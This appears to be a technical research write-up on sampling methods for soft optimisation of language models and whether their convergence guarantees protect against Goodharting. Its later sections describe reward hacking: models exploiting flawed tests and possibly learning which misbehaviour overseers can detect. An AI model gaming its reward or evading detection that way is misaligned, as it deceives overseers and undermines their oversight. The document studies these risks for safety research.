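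*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) warns that such chains can take exponentially many steps, especially on long texts. It targets a power of the base model's distribution, which is a Gibbs distribution with the model's log-probability as the reward. To avoid bad starting points, it samples from a series of intermediate distributions, starting each chain from the previous chain's output.

*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) studies a chain that repeatedly picks a position in a text and replaces the token there with one sampled from a masked language model. If every token always has positive probability, the chain converges to a single long-run distribution. That distribution need not be a Gibbs distribution for any chosen reward, because the model's predictions for different positions may not be consistent with any single distribution over whole texts.

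Diffusion language models turn masked or noisy text into finished text over many steps. To sample from them, *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a population of drafts instead of a single chain. At each step it generates several continuations and uses reward-based weights to copy the promising ones more often. Such methods generally approach their target distribution as the population grows.

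### A chain with a proved mixing time

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove a limit on the number of steps for their method, VGB. It uses a value function V, which estimates the average of exp(r̂/β) over completions of a partial answer sampled from the reference model. If V were exact, choosing each token with probability proportional to its reference probability times V would sample exactly from π_β.

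Small errors in V can add up. Suppose the task is to write a string of a's and b's, with all valid strings equally likely, and V is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a. The sampler then writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, the total variation distance from the target reaches about 0.55.

VGB corrects such errors by sometimes deleting the last token. At each step it stays put with probability ½. Otherwise, it moves as follows:

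- It adds a token with weight equal to the token's reference probability times V for the longer text.
- It deletes the last token with weight equal to V for the current text.

Multiplying these weights by the current text's reference probability gives the same product for adding a token as for deleting it again, so the chain is reversible. The chain can leave a finished answer y only by deleting its last token, and the product for that move is π_ref(y)·V(y). If V equals exp(r̂/β) for finished answers, the chain therefore visits them in proportion to π_β, even when V is wrong on partial answers.

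If V is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct value, the chain comes close to its long-run distribution in about H²·(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of tokens. The chain may end on an unfinished text, so getting a complete answer takes about H³ steps, or about H² with a modified version. Each step also requires evaluating V for many possible next tokens.

The bound depends on the temperature β through ε. If β·ln V is wrong by up to δ points, then 1 + ε = exp(δ/β), so the bound contains the factor exp(4δ/β). With δ = 0.1, this factor is 1.5 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.01. At low temperatures, the bound is therefore useful only if the value function is very accurate.

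Training doesn't provide such accuracy for every partial answer. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for errors that are small only on average over the target distribution. In that case, VGB gives most typical answers at least a certain fraction of their target probability. With H = 100 and ε = 1, that fraction can be as small as 1 in 192,000 for answers that together hold 90% of the target's probability. They also show that a small average error over the reference's outputs, which is easier to measure, isn't enough for any efficient algorithm.

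In experiments, VGB usually matched the target distribution better than token-by-token sampling, but it used more computation. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, the error in the distribution of lengths was 70 with VGB and 92 with token-by-token sampling. The tasks were small, with rewards of 0 or 1. The researchers also stopped each chain at its first finished answer, which can bias the result and isn't covered by the theorem.

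For whole answers with R/β of 5 or less, soft best-of-n is the simplest way to come close to π_β, and it needs at most a few thousand draws. When R/β is 10, the guarantee requires hundreds of thousands of draws, and VGB becomes a good alternative if the errors in its value function, in reward units, are only a fraction of β. Reinforcement learning needs far less computation per answer once training is finished, but none of these results guarantees that a language model trained this way will come close to π_β at any temperature.

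## Do these sampling guarantees support soft optimisation as a safeguard?

The convergence theorems alone are not evidence that soft optimisation is safe. They concern the proxy's Gibbs distribution π_β, and neither their assumptions nor their conclusions involve the true reward r*. If π_β puts most of its probability on exploits, a fast-mixing sampler will mostly produce exploits.

In the earlier example with a standard normal reference and a proxy reward of 3x, Langevin dynamics at β = 1 comes within 0.011 nats of its target after three units of time. By then, the average true reward has risen from 0 to 2.85 if the true reward is x, or fallen from 0 to −2.85 if it is −x. The constants, running time and KL divergence are the same in both cases.

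Langevin dynamics itself optimises the proxy. Vempala and Wibisono recall that it follows the steepest descent of KL(p‖π_β), where p is the current distribution. The size of each step is given by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. The KL-regularised objective equals β·ln Z − β·KL(p‖π_β), so reducing this divergence increases the penalised proxy reward, and faster convergence means the proxy is optimised faster.

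A good constant at low temperature can even be a warning, because it may be good only because the proxy is easy to maximise. *Optimization, Isoperimetric Inequalities, and Sampling via Lyapunov Potentials* (Chen and Sridharan, 2025) proves that if noiseless climbing reaches the best score from every starting point, then under mild conditions π_β satisfies a Poincaré inequality at low temperature. In the single-peak case that Chewi and Stromme analysed, the log-Sobolev constant gives the exact rate at which climbing succeeds.

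Recent work on policy optimisation has the same limitation, since the steps below require values to be bounded but not accurate. *Neural Actor--Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) defines a Gibbs policy for any bounded critic (a learned estimate of future reward). *A note on convergence of Wasserstein policy optimization* (2026) starts from a reference that satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality and uses the Holley–Stroock argument to extend the inequality to every policy along the optimisation path, under assumed regularity conditions.

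Nobody appears to have published a direct argument for or against treating these inequalities as safety evidence. Convergence to π_β does not support the claim, made in a comment under *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, that soft optimisation "directly removes Goodharting of the utility function". Wang and colleagues review samplers that approximate the Gibbs distribution, but their own method protects against reward hacking by calibrating on labelled answers, and approximating the distribution more closely can't replace that calibration.

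The inequalities can still contribute to a safety argument in three ways. The underlying mathematics is standard, but applying it to exploit rates, the covariance of the two rewards, and reward error is new, and no published safety analysis has tested it.

### Carrying a property from the target to the samples

Even if designers have shown that π_β rarely produces exploits, perhaps by using its cap on density ratios, they still need to show that their sampler comes close to π_β. A convergence theorem can show this. AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the same gap for methods that help people judge answers beyond their own ability. A safety proof about the equilibrium of a game between models applies only if training gets close enough to that equilibrium. AISI asks whether learning theory could detect a model that has stopped at a local minimum instead.

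By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2), so a sampler within 0.01 nats of π_β in KL gives every event a probability within 0.071 of its probability under π_β. This is accurate enough for common properties. If 90% of π_β's answers are good, at least 82.9% of the sampler's are too.

A sampling guarantee's numerical tolerance is not enough on its own to limit rare exploits. If exploits have a probability of one in a million under π_β, the same tolerance allows very different exploit rates depending on which measure of distance it applies to.

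| What the theorem guarantees about the sampler | Highest possible exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | 1.0% |
| KL divergence at most 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.01 | 0.01% |
| No output more than 1.01 times as likely as under π_β | 0.0001% |

Exploits can be 1,600 times more common than they should be and still add little to the KL divergence, as long as they make up less than 1% of outputs. A bound on the chi-squared divergence allows a smaller increase, and a cap on the density ratio applies to each output separately.

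To ensure that exploits are at most twice as common as under π_β, the chi-squared divergence must be no larger than π_β's exploit rate of about one in a million. The Poincaré inequality makes this achievable in continuous time, because lowering the divergence from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ takes at most a further 4.6/(βκ) units of time. With finite steps, designers would also have to make the steps smaller.

### A speed limit on the true reward

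A Poincaré inequality also restricts how the target changes with temperature. The true reward changes with λ = 1/β at the rate Cov(r*, r̂) under π_β. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L₁ points per unit of distance between outputs, and the proxy by at most L₂. (Such functions are called Lipschitz.) The Poincaré inequality then bounds their variances by L₁²/κ and L₂²/κ. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

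|dE[r*]/dλ| ≤ L₁·L₂/κ.

In the normal example with a true reward of −x, the constants are L₁ = 1, L₂ = 3 and κ = 1. The bound is 3, and the true reward falls by exactly 3 points for each unit of λ.

Designers could use this bound to decide how closely to space the values of λ they test. Suppose they measure an average true reward of 0.5 at λ = 1, and they know that L₁ = L₂ = 1 and that κ is at least 2 for every λ up to 1.2. The average true reward at λ = 1.2 is then at least 0.4, so they can move to that setting without first collecting new labels.

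The bound doesn't give the direction of the change, so it can't show that lowering the temperature will help. It also requires L₁, a property of the true reward that nobody can measure directly. The bound is informative only when κ is large enough, because the covariance of two bounded rewards never exceeds a quarter of the product of their ranges.

AISI's agenda includes a more useful goal, which is to find a way to split each training update into a part that raises the true reward and a "Goodharting" part that raises only the proxy. An exact split exists along the path of Gibbs distributions. The proxy equals a multiple of the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the current policy. At that moment, the remainder contributes to the proxy's growth but not to any change in the true reward. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the current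 policy, the remainder's share of the proxy's growth is 1 − ρ².

In the earlier three-outcome example, this share is 11% at the reference and more than 99.9% at λ = 0.43, where the true reward peaks. The Poincaré inequality limits the total size of the two parts but can't separate them. AISI's question concerns real training runs, which don't necessarily follow this path.

### Smooth errors have thin tails

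The most useful of the three results does not depend on a sampler. If the reference satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant α, and the reward error e = r̂ − r* changes by at most L points per unit of distance, then the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ = L/√α.

The proof is known as Herbst's argument. Tilt the reference by the error, which gives the distribution p_t proportional to π_ref·exp(t·e). The logarithm of its density ratio to the reference has a slope of at most t·L, so the log-Sobolev inequality gives

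KL(p_t‖π_ref) ≤ t²L²/(2α).

The definition of a sub-Gaussian error requires a bound on ψ(t) = ln E_ref[exp(t·(e − E_ref[e]))]. The derivative of ψ(t)/t is KL(p_t‖π_ref)/t², which is at most L²/(2α). Since ψ(t)/t tends to zero as t does, it is at most tL²/(2α), so ψ(t) is at most t²L²/(2α), as the definition requires.

Substituting this σ into the earlier floor under the true reward gives

gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − L·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)/α).

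This bound rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because the average error can't grow while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. It holds for any policy π, including one trained by reinforcement learning that falls short of the optimum.

The bound doesn't exclude ordinary over-optimisation. In the normal example at β = 1, the policy gains 9 points of proxy reward at a KL divergence of 4.5 nats. If the true reward is x, the error is 2x, so L = 2 and the bound guarantees a gain of 9 − 6 = 3 points. If the true reward is −x, the error is 4x, so L = 4 and the bound allows a loss of 3 points (9 − 12 = −3). In both cases, the true reward changes by exactly the amount the bound gives.

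Under light optimisation, when the Gibbs distribution stays close to the reference, it raises the expected proxy reward by about √(2·KL) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. The floor therefore guarantees an improvement if that standard deviation exceeds L/√α. In the example the standard deviation is 3, so this condition holds when L/√α is 2 but not when it is 4.

Thin tails also limit proxy gains. Mroueh suggests raising that limit by using a reference policy whose rewards have heavier tails. This would allow more improvement, but it would also remove the protection against over-optimisation if the heavier tails came from the reward model's errors.

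The same argument applies with π_β in place of the reference. If π_β satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, a sampler's average true reward differs from that of π_β by at most L₁·√(2·KL(p‖π_β)/α), where α is now the log-Sobolev constant of π_β. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) uses a closely related fact to turn convergence in KL into convergence in Wasserstein distance.

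### Are rewards over text smooth?

The covariance bound and the error bound both require a distance between outputs under which the rewards change gradually. For text, one candidate is the number of tokens that differ, but the true reward does not change gradually under this distance. Inserting "not" into a medical instruction, or changing one digit in a calculation, can make a good answer worthless.

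A rough calculation shows how smooth the rewards would have to be. Suppose an answer has n independent tokens, the rewards and the error each span a range R, and replacing one token changes the error by at most L. By McDiarmid's inequality, the error is sub-Gaussian with scale L·√n/2. The range alone gives a scale of R/2, so smoothness improves the bound only when L is below R/√n. The covariance bound has a similar threshold because a chain that resamples one token at a time has a spectral gap of 1/n.

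| Tokens in the answer | Largest useful change in error per token | Largest useful change in each reward per token (covariance bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% of the range | 10% of the range |
| 500 | 4.5% | 3.2% |

A single wrong digit can change the true reward by far more than this. Dependence between tokens can also shrink the spectral gap, which worsens the problem.

Distance could also be measured between the reward model's internal representations. The layer that outputs the score is usually linear, so the score is smooth in that layer's input representation, with L₂ equal to the length of the layer's weight vector. But the error is smooth only if the true reward is smooth too. A correct proof and a proof with one subtle mistake may have nearly identical representations but very different true rewards, and the reward model fails on such pairs. A distance that separated them would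 have to track quality, and finding one would solve much of the original problem.

No one seems to have measured smoothness directly. The closest evidence is an adversarial search by Kwa and colleagues. After 1,000 rounds of token replacement, the best sequence scored only 1.9 points above the typical answer. This suggests that extreme peaks are not easy to find in that reward model, but it does not bound how much one token can change the score.

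### Two basins

Slow mixing can itself keep a policy away from exploits. A reviewer of the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects to models that treat error as independent of quality, because a proxy typically behaves differently in different domains. In the simplest such case, the score has two peaks, each surrounded by a region called a basin.

Suppose outputs lie on a line and the reference is uniform, so the score equals the proxy reward. The proxy reward has two peaks. Outputs around the lower peak are honest answers with a true reward of 1, and outputs around the other, which is 2 points higher, are exploits with a true reward of −5. Between the peaks, the proxy reward falls to a minimum 10 points below the honest peak. The curvature has magnitude 1 at both peaks and at the minimum. At β = 1, the Gibbs distribution gives exploits 88% of the probability. The Eyring–Kramers formula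 gives the following approximate results for Langevin dynamics that starts among the honest answers.

| Running time | Exploits | Average true reward | KL from π_β (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.96 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 6.9% | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| 100,000 | 49% | −1.96 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 88% | −4.28 | Below 0.001 |

The true reward falls as the sampler approaches its target. A developer who stopped after 1,000 units would have a good policy and might credit the temperature for it, although the barrier was responsible.

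The speed limit on the true reward is far too high to be informative here, because 1/κ is about 122,000, even though the covariance at β = 1 is only about −1.3.

Softening the optimisation can make this sampler worse, because extra noise helps it cross the barrier.

| β | Exploits after 1,000 units | True reward after 1,000 units | True reward under π_β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | −2.4 | −3.4 |
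| 1 | 0.7% | 0.96 | −4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | 1.00 | −4.9 |

The highest of the three temperatures is the least harmful under the Gibbs distribution but by far the most harmful after 1,000 units of actual sampling. Tests on the trapped sampler would therefore lead designers to lower the temperature, and the damage would appear when someone improved the sampler.

*Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II* (2018) presents a better sampler for this situation, combining Langevin dynamics with tempering. The process moves between several temperatures and crosses barriers at the high ones. At β = 5, crossing from the honest basin takes about 50 units of time, so a tempered sampler for β = 1 could find the exploits quickly and settle at an average true reward of −4.3. A chain that proposed fresh draws from the reference would find them even sooner because it wouldn't have to cross the barrier.

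The barrier can also do harm. If the honest peak were higher but the process started among the exploits, the barrier would keep it there for about 138,000 units of time, even though the target favoured honest answers.

### Can designers rely on slow mixing?

A barrier could provide a guarantee if designers knew where it was. Suppose a reversible Markov chain starts from its target distribution restricted to a safe set of answers and has, on average over that distribution, a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the set in one step. Its chance of leaving within 1,000 steps is then at most 0.1%. But to calculate this bound, designers need to know which answers are unsafe and how likely the chain is to reach them. With that knowledge, they could usually reject the unsafe answers directly.

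*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that estimation error and misspecified goals will always leave some gap between the intended and the learned objective, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. An unknown barrier limits optimisation, but its strength depends on the sampler, the starting point and the temperature, any of which may change for reasons unrelated to safety.

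Experiments on reward hacking in code show that a different prompt or model family can remove most of the delay that provides such protection. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, Qwen models used new exploits much more often only when asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. These models learned through gradient training, not Langevin dynamics, so the comparison with barriers is only an analogy.

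The rarity of an exploit at the start of training does not reliably protect against it either. *Steering RL training* tests ways of preventing reward hacking and focuses on hacks that are extremely rare or undetectable in the base model but that the model learns during training. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* warns that models may come to understand which misbehaviour their overseers can detect. A model that understands how its answers are scored could construct an exploit directly, without passing through the low-scoring drafts that would stop a random process.

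Ordinary training noise may also make optimisation soft by accident. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, argues that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size is already a soft optimiser. Each step uses a random batch of data, so the weights keep fluctuating around a minimum of the loss instead of settling on it. For a single weight with step size η, batch size B and gradient noise of variance v per example, the long-run distribution is approximately a Gibbs distribution with temperature ηv/(2B), so doubling the batch size halves the temperature. With many weights, training rarely gets very close to the minimum.

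This softness applies to the network's weights, which still fluctuate around a minimum of the proxy loss, so every network near that minimum may produce the same exploit. The calculation also approximates the loss as quadratic around one minimum, so it can't predict when training might move to another. The AI Safety Camp team acknowledges that developers rarely train with a constant step size, and only conjectures that its conclusion extends to methods they do use, such as Adam.
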